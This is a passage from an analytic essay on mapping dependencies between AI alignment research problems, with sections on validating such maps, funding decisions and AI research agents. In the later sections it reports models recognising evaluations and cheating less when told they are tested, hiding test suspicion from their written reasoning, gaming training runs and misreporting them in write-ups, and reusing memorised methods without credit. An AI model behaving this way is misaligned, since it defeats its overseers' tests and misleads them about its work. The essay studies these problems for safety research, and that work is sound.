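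The illusion reverses in a dependency map for alignment, because the map lists what has to go right instead of what has to go wrong. If someone reported medians from it, uncertainty would make success look less likely.

The choice between the two kinds of list reflects a real disagreement, which the follow-up also describes. Nate Soares argues that survival requires many things to go right, because many groups are developing AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Others, including Holden Karnofsky, think that people could muddle through without a complete plan, as they have with earlier threats. A longer list of requirements is more likely to leave out some alternative. The figure of 0.013 is the chance that one plan works as written, and the risk of missing alternatives seems a good reason to distrust it, or any similar product from a map with only one route, as a forecast.

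Timing is also part of a model's structure. An essay written for an Open Philanthropy contest criticized Carlsmith's model for giving the steps to catastrophe probabilities but no dates. The risk also depends on whether someone solves alignment, or an unrelated disaster happens, before the catastrophe can occur. The essay kept Carlsmith's steps, with their probabilities fixed at the averages from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and added thousands of simulations of which outcome would come first, using dates drawn from the same survey. Adding timing lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%.

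The survey's median dates explain part of this. The median dates for catastrophe fall between 2054 and 2057, and the median for a solution to alignment is 2060, slightly too late. Alignment came first in about a fifth of the responses, but a model that uses only medians ignores them. Some of the fall in the estimate doesn't reflect a better outcome, because in those simulations a different disaster came first. Adding outcomes that can happen first could only have lowered the estimate, but the size of the change depends on a survey that the author admits had ambiguous questions, and on the assumption that people solve alignment in a single step that removes all the risk.

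A deadline also makes a problem's position in the graph matter again. Suppose that each of the original eight problems takes two years and L takes three. The chain from T through V, X, O and G to C takes 12 years, while the route through L takes 11. If people need the safety case within 11 years, only the route through L is fast enough. L becomes load-bearing, extra work on V helps only if it saves at least a year, and the chance of success falls from 0.020 to about 0.010. S and H could each start three years late without delaying anything.

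## Checking the map for missing, wrong and outdated links

A map with no transitivity errors can still leave out a real dependency, include one that never existed, or keep one that was real when the group drew the map but no longer is. The calculations still run in all three cases, so people have to look for these faults by comparing the map with something outside it.

### Comparing a map with who talks to whom

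A missing link usually becomes apparent when researchers keep asking another group for results, or stop work to wait for them, although the map's cell for that pair of problems is blank. One test is therefore to compare the map with a record of who asks whom for technical information.

*The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles, 2004) made this comparison for the PW4098, a large Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the high-pressure turbine. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams into the same eight systems, so a map of the components could be compared directly with a map of the teams.

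For the map of components, design experts described what each component needed from the others to work. They considered five types of dependency, such as a fixed distance, a load or a flow of energy, and rated each from −2 to +2. A negative rating marked an effect the design had to avoid, such as vibration passing between parts. The experts recorded 569 of 2,862 possible interfaces. Sosa and colleagues added up the ratings for each interface, ignoring the signs, and classed 250 interfaces as strong and 319 as weak.

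For the map of teams, key members of each team reported how often they had asked other teams for technical information and how critical that information was. Three of the 60 teams didn't answer, so the researchers assumed that their contacts went both ways. They also left out six integration teams, which had no component of their own and dealt with almost everyone. The other 54 teams had 423 contacts.

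| | Experts recorded an interface | Experts recorded no interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams had direct contact** | 349 | 74 |
| **Teams had no direct contact** | 220 | 2,219 |

The two maps agree in 90% of the cells, mostly because both are blank there. But 39% of the interfaces had no matching contact, and the experts' map did not predict 17% of the contacts.

The 74 unpredicted contacts may indicate links missing from the experts' map. Some were about indirect effects through a third component, and a map of direct links rightly leaves those effects out. Others were about critical interfaces that the experts hadn't identified. In one case, a team working on the low-pressure turbine realized it had to meet a fan team about a test that would send high loads through the whole engine.

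The 220 interfaces without a contact were already on the map. Many of these gaps were probably harmless, because a team could get the information through a third team or already knew it from the previous engine.

Both kinds of mismatch were more common between systems than within them, as an online supplement by Sosa and colleagues shows:

| | Within one system | Between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces with a matching contact | 81% of 231 | 48% of 338 |
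| Contacts that the experts' map predicted | 90% of 208 | 75% of 215 |

Contacts between systems were thus about two and a half times as likely to be missing from the experts' map as contacts within a system. The gaps were widest between systems that Sosa and colleagues call modular, meaning that they share interfaces with only a few neighboring systems. Between these systems, teams discussed only 36% of the interfaces, and the experts' map predicted only 62% of the contacts.

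Teams from different systems discussed 54% of the strong interfaces between them and 45% of the weak ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In later interviews, engineers confirmed that they had mistaken many strong interfaces between systems for weak ones.

Sosa and colleagues found that the connection between having an interface and talking about it was stronger across boundaries than within systems, once their statistical models accounted for how interfaces and contacts both cluster within systems. They had expected the opposite. So people may fail to discuss an interface across a boundary because they have fewer dealings in which a problem could come up, rather than because of the boundary itself.

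Two of the program's major setbacks happened because teams working on different modular systems had not dealt with a strong interface between them. In one case, excessive loads damaged hardware in early tests, and the company had to redesign components and rebuild the test engines. In the other, excessive loads shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody noticed until the first engines were in service. The article reports that the second problem cost substantially more to fix, but gives no amounts. Both interfaces were already on the experts' map, so a better map would not have prevented either setback unless it had also prompted the teams to talk.

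The study covers one engine at one company, and a conversation doesn't prove that a dependency exists. Still, it is a good reason to start checking a map at the blank cells between problems that different groups work on, and to include someone from each group. Pratt & Whitney's managers did something similar for the next engine, forming new teams or extending the duties of existing ones to handle the critical interfaces that the comparison had revealed.

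### Whether alignment's research communities have the same gaps

Alignment researchers also work in separate communities, though the best evidence concerns a wider division than the ones on the eight-problem map. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort them into AI safety, which includes technical alignment, and AI ethics, which deals more with bias, fairness and accountability. They then counted co-authorships rather than citations, because citations are a noisier sign of working together.

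In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. These three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the calculation leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network. The 83.1% therefore seems to cover only authors who had worked on one subject, and the field as a whole is probably less divided than it suggests.

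Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. However, when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

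A stronger result is that only 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher could reach each other in five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers were labelled at random.

A shortage of joint papers suggests where to look for missing dependencies, but it doesn't show that anyone has missed one, since people can read work by researchers they never write with. Roytburg and Miller propose that methods from ethics research for involving the public in design could help define the human values that scalable oversight is meant to serve. On the eight-problem map, that would be an input to goal specification (S) from a problem that isn't on the list. A group of only safety researchers might not think to add it.

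The two literatures may also be separate because their communities' aims conflict, rather than through neglect. Jha and colleagues call the proposals to unify them premature, because data on who works with whom can't show whether the aims conflict. If they do, adding links between the literatures would make the map look more complete while hiding the disagreement.

The study doesn't measure the divisions that matter most for the eight-problem map, such as the one between people who read models' internals (V) and people who design oversight methods (O), but someone could apply the same method to them. If two groups collaborate often and the map shows no link between their problems, it may be missing one. A link between problems whose groups never work together would deserve the kind of attention that the two engine interfaces didn't get.

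### Removing one disputed link

If a link is wrong, some team will eventually produce a usable result without the thing it supposedly needed, but that could take years. In the meantime, people can run a sensitivity test, which means removing a doubtful link and repeating the calculation to see how much a conclusion relies on that link.

"V needs O" is perhaps the most doubtful link on the eight-problem map. Removing it changes the driving power of four problems:

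| | S | H | T | V | X | O | G | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With all ten links** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Without "V needs O"** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The loop disappears, so researchers could finish V, then exploration hacking (X), then O. V and X no longer depend on goal specification (S) or work on human error (H), because they did so only through O. S and H therefore drop to 4. Test models (T) keep their score of 6, since V still depends on them and X, O, G and C still depend on V. Changing the answer to one question that reasonable people dispute has turned a three-way tie for first place into a clear lead for T.

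It would be a mistake to conclude that T is the real leader. Removing each of the other links in turn gives different winners:

| Link removed | Highest driving power | Is there still a loop? |
|---|---|---|
| O needs S | H, T | Yes |
| O needs H | S, T | Yes |
| O needs X | S, H | No |
| X needs V | S, H, X | No |
| V needs T | S, H | Yes |
| V needs O | T | No |
| G needs O | S, H, T | Yes |
| C needs O, C needs X, or C needs G | S, H, T | Yes |

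T leads alone in one of the ten cases, shares the lead in six and loses it in three. S and H each lead or share the lead in eight. Removing "C needs O" or "C needs X" changes no scores, because the safety case (C) still depends on O and X through other links, so a group with limited time has little reason to debate either link.

The same test works for links that may be missing. Of the 46 blank cells, 18 already stand for indirect needs, so adding a link there would leave every score unchanged. "G needs V", one of the doubtful blanks, is among these 18. Adding a link in any of the other 28 would change some scores, and in 21 of them it would break the tie between S, H and T. For example, if T needed V, T would join the loop, and S and H would lead with 7 to T's 6.

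In all 28 cases, though, one or more of S, H and T has the highest score. The map therefore supports the claim that the most widely needed problems are among these three, but not any ranking of them.

### Removing links at random

More than one link may be wrong. To allow for this, a computer can make thousands of copies of the map, remove each link from each copy with some fixed probability, and count the copies in which a finding still holds. On a map this small, some results are easy to work out by hand.

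Suppose every link has a 10% chance of being wrong. The loop needs all three of its links, so its chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The finding that the safety case needs V has about an 89% chance of being right. It relies on "X needs V", but C can reach X directly, through O, or through G and O, so losing one of those routes rarely matters.

The links can have different probabilities. If the group were evenly split on "V needs O" and gave the other links 90%, the loop's chance of surviving would fall to about 41%. The chance that the safety case needs V would stay at 89%, because it doesn't depend on the disputed link. People could roughly estimate these probabilities from the recorded votes, though even a unanimous group can be wrong.

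A group should choose the threshold for reporting a finding before running the test. With a threshold of 80%, it would report that the safety case needs V, and either leave out the loop or describe it as uncertain. If people chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could set it just low enough to keep their favorite finding.

Random shuffling, as in the co-authorship study, can also show whether a pattern reflects something about particular problems or would appear on almost any map with the same number of links into and out of each problem. A computer can rewire the map at random while keeping those numbers fixed. If T scored about as high on most of the rewired maps, its score would mainly reflect how many links it has, and people could have learned as much by counting marks in the original matrix.

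### Having separate groups draw the same map

Sensitivity tests show what small changes to the original map would do, but not whether another group would have started with a very different map. The obvious way to find out is to have separate groups map the same list of problems, using the same definition of "needs", without conferring until they have finished.

The percentage of cells on which two groups agree is the simplest comparison, but it overstates their agreement because most cells are blank. Suppose each group marks ten of the 56 cells, and seven marks are in the same place. The groups then agree on those seven cells and on 43 blank ones, which is 89% of the total. Two groups that each placed ten marks at random would agree on about 71% of cells on average. In the engine study, where agreement was 90%, the level expected by chance is also about 71%.

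Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two groups above have a kappa of about 0.63. If they had put only two of their ten marks in the same cells, they would still agree on 71% of the cells, but kappa would be only about 0.03.

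A single number isn't enough to decide how to handle the disagreement. In this example, the groups should compare their written reasons for the six cells that only one group marked. If people understood "needs" differently, the groups should fix the definition. If people understood it the same way but disagreed about the research, the cell is uncertain and belongs in the sensitivity test. Averaging the answers into half a link would hide the cause of the disagreement.

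The overlap between two maps also gives a rough estimate of how many links both groups missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, from two rounds of trapping. If all the marked links are real and the groups worked independently, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 7, or about 14. The groups found 13 different links between them, so they probably missed about one. If they had only two links in common, the estimate would be 50, and each map would be missing most of the links.

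The estimate is too low if both groups tend to miss the same links. The engine study suggests this is likely when everyone comes from one community. Two groups of oversight researchers might agree closely because neither knows much about reading internals. Comparing a group of oversight researchers with a group of interpretability researchers would be more informative, even though their kappa would probably be lower.

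### When models start to recognize tests

Links can also go out of date. The rework model from engineering assumes that tasks and links stay fixed during a project, but in alignment research both depend partly on what the latest AI models do. Writing down the reason for each link and each blank cell makes it easier to spot when one is outdated.

One such reason is that people can learn how a model will behave by testing it. This assumes the model behaves in tests much as it does elsewhere, which becomes doubtful if the model can distinguish tests from other situations.

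UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes findings from the institute's pre-release tests of AI models. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model considers this almost every time, developers can no longer assume that their tests look like ordinary work, even if the model doesn't conclude that it is being tested or change its behavior.

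There is some evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior in the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also shows how quickly a map can become outdated, since only four days earlier peralice had published a post describing how models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious.

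When a model recognizes tests, this mostly weakens the evidence from its good behavior. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model behaves well in 99% of tests. A misaligned one behaves well in 99% of the tests it recognizes and 40% of those it doesn't. These numbers are invented, except for the 96% in the table, which is borrowed to show what would happen if the model recognized that share of its tests.

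| Chance that the model is aligned | If it never recognizes tests | If it recognizes 96% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After it behaves well | 71% | 51% |
| After it behaves badly | 2% | 23% |

In the right-hand column, developers learn almost nothing from a good result, but a bad one should still worry them. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked its targets even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

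If behavior is weak evidence, developers have to find out why a model behaved well, and its written reasoning may not be enough. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's internal tools showed that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Claims about behavior therefore depend more on checking the model's internals than they did when models rarely recognized tests.

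On the eight-problem map, the cell in row G under V is blank because the example relies on continued training to keep behavior stable in deployment. Developers would normally confirm this stability by watching the model. If the model behaves well because it notices the checks, they need V to show that it would also behave well unchecked.

Adding "G needs V" changes none of the scores, since G already needs V indirectly. But it matters a lot on the version of the map in which learning theory (L) is an alternative to V. L's only use there was to let researchers solve X without V. If G needs V directly, the safety case can't succeed without V, whatever happens to L. V and T become load-bearing again, and the chance of completing the safety case in that example falls from 0.020 back to 0.013, so the alternative route no longer has any benefit.

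The case for leaving the cell in row T under V blank also looks weaker. If a test model hid its planted aim whenever it detected a check, its makers couldn't confirm the aim from behavior alone and would need V. The people working on V, in turn, need such models to show that their tools work.

These links are not yet certain, because better tests might restore the value of behavior as evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an evaluation that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri, the open-source testing tool from Anthropic that it builds on. AISI also ran tasks based on its staff's real use of Claude through the simulation, which helped separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If such tests became indistinguishable from real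 work, G would have another way to get the evidence it needs. However, the newest models will probably be harder to fool than the ones in that study.

Current tools for reading a model's internals don't fully meet the need either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2. Using internal readouts, Anthropic found strong signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure isn't comparable with AISI's 96%, because it comes from different tests and counts something narrower. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A safety case would need that estimate more than a count of transcripts.

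A practical safeguard is to give every link and every doubtful blank a date and a condition for rechecking it. For the blank in row G, the condition might be that telling a model about a test changes its rate of bad behavior by more than ten percentage points. Fable 5.2 would meet this condition, though Fable 5.1 would not have. The condition only helps if someone checks it after each major release.

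### Testing the method on the past

A map can pass all these checks and still fail to identify bottlenecks. Independent groups might agree on a stable, up-to-date map whose highest-scoring problem turns out not to matter much. A more direct test is to draw a map using only what people knew at an earlier date, then check whether the problem that later held up the work scores highest.

The engineering studies described so far don't do this. The Ford workshop produced a new ranking of problems, but nobody compared it with what later went wrong. At General Motors, the matrix helped persuade the company to study heat in brakes, which is different from predicting a delay. Sosa and colleagues connect the engine's setbacks to interfaces that teams hadn't discussed, but only after the setbacks had happened.

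Their figures allow a rough guess at how useful a warning would have been. Both setbacks involved strong interfaces between different systems whose teams had no direct contact. A manager who had known this in time could have narrowed the list from 569 interfaces to about 53, including both that led to setbacks. But about 51 of the 53 warnings would have been about interfaces that led to neither setback. Acting on every warning might be worthwhile if each takes one meeting, but not if it means moving a research team to a new problem.

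A map of debate research from 2019 would probably have had no row for obfuscated arguments, a problem that Beth Barnes described only in 2020 and that later undermined the early debate protocols. Removing links or comparing groups would not have helped, because everyone would have started from the same incomplete list of problems. A fair test on past research therefore has to let the people drawing the map make their own list, and count a missing problem as a failure.

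The debate safety case from May 2025 is too recent to judge. Buhl and colleagues singled out exploration hacking, but several other problems in the sketch were also still open in late 2026. Until researchers solve most of these problems, nobody can tell which one was blocking the rest.

Hindsight makes such tests difficult because alignment researchers already know which problems turned out to be hard, and they may draw a map of 2019 that leads to the right answer. One remedy is to recruit specialists from another field and give them only documents from before the chosen date. The organizers should also define "held up the work" in advance, so that they can't choose whichever definition matches the map. For example, they could define the problem that held up the work as the one whose result other teams waited for longest.

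One success would prove little, because if a map has eight problems, a random guess has a one-in-eight chance of naming the right one. Naming it in five of ten past projects would be much stronger evidence, since random guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. A more demanding comparison is with a simple vote among experts, because a vote takes far less work than a map. If the vote did equally well, the map would need another justification, such as helping people understand the problems.

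People can avoid hindsight by publishing a dated map now and checking it later. UK AISI did something similar in May 2026, when it forecast how the foundations of overseeing AI systems were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) then tracked the relevant properties in tests of new models and reported in December that many were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute was checking its own forecast after only seven months, and the forecast concerned the direction of change rather than which problem would hold up the others. Mapmakers could test a dependency map in the same way if they named a bottleneck, the date by which they expected it to cause delays, and the results that would show they were wrong.

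## Using the map to direct research

A funder with a finished map still has to decide which people and projects to fund. A bottleneck deserves the next grant only if extra work on it would lead to progress. That depends on how tractable the problem is, how many people already work on it, what skills the available researchers have, and how much time is left.

### What the next grant would change

The number of people already working on a problem can matter more than its position on the map. In the earlier example without a loop or an alternative route, adding 0.1 to the chance of solving V (verifying internals) helped the safety case more than doing the same for H (human error in judging). Suppose that 40 people work on V and five on H, that doubling the team on either problem adds 0.05 to its chance of success, and that a funder can pay for five more people. Adding them to H would double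 the team and raise the chance from 0.5 to 0.55, making the safety case 10% more likely. Adding them to V would raise the chance from 0.3 to about 0.309, making the safety case only about 3% more likely.

The doubling rule is an invented way to express diminishing returns. Surveys like Arb's can provide rough team sizes, but nobody has measured how much a larger team helps with any of these problems.

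The comparison also assumes the five people would be equally good at either problem. Researchers who have spent years studying models' internals may get much less done on H, which draws more on psychology. With these numbers, the funder should still put them on H unless they would be less than about a fifth as productive there.

Some problems can wait. In the example with an 11-year deadline, people could start on H three years late without delaying anything, so a funder who could fund only one problem this year might reasonably choose another. But grants take time to have an effect. If recruiting a team takes a year and learning the subject takes another, the funder can wait only one year before making the grant.

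Tractability is the hardest of these to judge from outside. A funder can test it by asking applicants what they would try in the first three months and what result would make them give up. If nobody can propose a first experiment, a large grant probably won't help yet. Tractability was easier to judge for General Motors' brakes, because better models of heat could replace some of the company's slow physical tests.

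The table gives a starting point for four common cases.

| Case | What to fund | Example | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every route needs the problem, and extra effort speeds it up | Fund it first, until another problem becomes the slowest or new people add little | Test models (T), if more teams could build a varied set sooner | Another problem now sets the finishing date |
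| Every route needs the problem, and extra effort doesn't seem to help | Pay for short attempts with different methods, for dividing the problem into parts, and for finding a way around it. Delay large projects that would be worthless without it | Exploration hacking (X), if every proposed guarantee fails | One method starts to work, or someone shows that none can |
| The problem belongs to a coupled block | Fund the whole block under a shared plan, with frequent exchange of results. Pay someone to test whether the weakest link is real | Scalable oversight (O), X and V | The link turns out to be unnecessary, so the teams can work in order |
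| There is another route | Fund both routes while they are cheap and likely to fail for different reasons, then concentrate on the better one | V and learning theory (L) | One route fails or gets far ahead |

A problem can fit more than one row. X is part of the coupled block, and every route needs it. If effort on X produced little progress, a funder would want to support several short attempts at X and just enough work on O and V for the block to keep progressing. In the meantime, O's designers would assume a result for X (tearing). Funding O and V on the usual scale would risk a lot of money on that assumption.

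### Whether to attack the hardest part first

People disagree most about the second row. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for starting with the problem that looks least solvable. Suppose a plan for alignment requires solutions to A, B and C, and C may be unsolvable. Any years spent on A are wasted if C can't be solved. Starting with A is especially tempting when it gives quick feedback, because the people working on it feel they are making progress.

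The post makes an exception for work on A that would help with C or show whether C can be solved. It distinguishes solving A as a step toward C from "avoiding C, because it seems hard".

One commenter would start with C if three things were true: there is some reason to expect that the whole problem can be solved, people can't get most of the value without solving the hardest part, and it isn't easy to check whether the approaches to A and B work in practice. The commenter thought this combination "barely ever happens".

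One example is a company that matches parents with daycare places. It has to balance its marketing between parents and providers, check that providers have licenses, and run a booking system that is always accurate and always available, even when someone's phone loses its connection. The booking system runs into the CAP problem, which is that a system storing data in several places can't guarantee both accuracy and availability when the connection between those places fails. A founder who insisted on solving this first would get nowhere. In practice, such failures are rare enough that the company can accept an occasional booking conflict.

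The post's writer replied that a company can make some money without fully solving any of these problems, whereas alignment needs every part. An AI built with 90% of the necessary understanding would be roughly 0% aligned and would kill people. The commenter considered this an open question, and suspected that the disagreement depended on whether a single self-improving AI will end up controlling everything. If it won't, solutions to A and B have some value even if nobody solves C. They might make a partial solution to C good enough, or lead people to an alternative.

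The two also disagreed about what should be on the list. The commenter had suggested three items for alignment: (A) reading what a model has learned, (B) measuring how unfamiliar an input is to the model, and (C) the principal-agent problem, or how to get someone to act in another's interest. The writer objected that solving C would amount to solving alignment, so this list hadn't divided the problem. On a proper list, every item is necessary, and people keep splitting the large ones until they can see how to solve each part. There may then be no hardest part left, and people would just have to decide which problem to split next.

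Much of this disagreement is about facts that a map can record. The post assumes that there is a list of essential problems and that partial solutions to them are worthless. The commenter expects either a route around C or a weaker version of C that would be good enough, as it was for the booking system. Marking the alternatives and writing down what counts as a usable result would at least show which of these claims people dispute. People can't use the map to determine whether 90% of a solution to alignment is worth anything.

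Even if every problem is necessary, starting with the one most likely to fail can be a mistake. Suppose one team has to solve both goal specification (S) and H, one after the other, and will stop if either fails. H has a 0.5 chance of success and takes four years. S has a 0.6 chance and takes one year. The expected time is

- 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 years if the team starts with H
- 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 years if it starts with S.

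S should come first, even though it is more likely to succeed, because the team will learn much sooner whether it can be solved. In general, the team should start with the problem that has the highest chance of failure per year of work. That figure is 0.4 for S and 0.125 for H. Starting with a quick test of H would be better still. If a three-month pilot exposed half of the cases in which H would fail, the team could run the pilot, then work on S, then H, and the expected time would drop to 2.8 years.

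The order matters less to a funder, who can pay for work on A and C at the same time. The commenter wanted people working on all three problems, in case C proved solvable. A bigger worry for a funder is that nearly all the good applications may be for A, because a convincing plan is much easier to write when people know how to approach the problem.

### How the Alignment Project chose what to fund

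UK AISI was well placed to fund research according to its dependencies because it had published an agenda based on them in May 2025. Two months later it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund with over £15 million. That was a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

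By February 2026 other funders had joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and the total had reached £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants.

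The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average was about £450,000.

The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language.
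- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

On the eight-problem map, LawZero's project would probably belong with O. The Stanford project is closer to L, the alternative to V. The economists' project doesn't fit neatly in any row.

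Dependencies played little visible part in these choices. UK AISI grouped its research questions by discipline, ordered them roughly from theoretical to empirical, and welcomed proposals on problems it hadn't listed. It also emphasized areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrate. None of the five criteria for the shortlist mentions whether other work depends on a project's result. Reviewers may have considered this when they judged relevance, but the institute hasn't published their reasoning. The agenda probably influenced the choices indirectly, because many of the alignment questions came from the work on debate.

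A broad set of grants is reasonable if most problems are independent, as the institute believes, or if nobody knows which approach will work. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, made the second argument in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". But 60 good projects could still leave a problem that many others depend on without a grant. The institute could check by placing the projects on a map and looking for rows with no project. It could also look for linked problems whose grantees never talk to each other.

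There may be no later round to fill the gaps. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round to open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. This uncertainty strengthens the case for using the first round to fund problems that block others.

### How research agents move the bottleneck

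AI agents have reduced the effort needed for some kinds of research much more than for others. Mathematics changed fastest in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that a model the company had begun training on August 28 had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On October 6, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released a broad set of results, including proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced further results in mathematics, computer science and physics.

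This matters for the gaps that UK AISI restates as mathematical problems, because closing one may now take far less time and money than the institute could have expected in 2025.

A proof still leaves work for people. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and it asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. In alignment, someone also has to show that the theorem applies to real models and real arguments. A proof checker would probably have caught the error in the early version of the prover-estimator result, but it couldn't have shown whether the arguments people care about are stable, or whether training reaches the equilibrium the theorem describes.

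The deadline example shows how a bottleneck could move if AI made mathematics faster. Every problem there took two years except L, which took three, and the route through L took 11 years. If AI cut the work on L to six months, that route would take 8.5 years. If AI also halved the work on X, L and X would be finished after 18 months, but O couldn't start until S and H were finished, which would take two years. The whole route would then take eight years. Speeding up L or X any further would gain nothing, because S and H, which could originally have waited, would now be the bottleneck.

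Agents have been much less successful at open-ended research, where nobody can state in advance exactly what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper, which the original researchers then reviewed. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

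The agents proposed ideas similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget for model use. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the research.

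Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and different software and saw nearly all of the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by people, which the models had never seen, and gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described these repeats in its working as "purely to fish for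 better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its final write-up.

Newer models did better, though they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method, which it had apparently memorized in training, without acknowledging the source. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks, but stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. More recent models also fall short on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

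These results suggest estimating separately how much of each problem on a dependency map is proof, engineering or judgment. T includes a lot of engineering, so agents might shorten it considerably. They may help less with S and H, where much of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. A group could rate the tasks within each row of its map the same way.

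### Whether people can trust automated alignment research

If agents become good enough to do alignment research, people will have to judge what they produce. Carlsmith examines this problem in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He wants developers to aim first for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He expects AI systems to have the necessary ability before any of them could escape human control, but he sees evaluation as a potentially fundamental barrier to getting them to use it well.

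Developers improve an AI system by rewarding good work, or at least by noticing bad work and changing something. If they can't tell good alignment research from bad, the system may learn to cheat on whatever they measure or to tell them what they already believe. It may also produce work nobody knows how to assess. All of this can happen even if the system isn't scheming (deliberately working against people to gain power).

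Some kinds of alignment research are harder to evaluate than others. Evaluation is easiest when a single number measures progress, such as how often a model cheats. Experiments on AI models usually require more interpretation, but Carlsmith compares them to work in biology and physics, where people have a good record of recognizing sound results because they can run further experiments or check the mathematics. He worries most about conceptual research, such as identifying new dangers or assembling a safety case. When no experiment or proof can settle a question, people can only think and argue about it, and long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that this is a weak way to evaluate claims.

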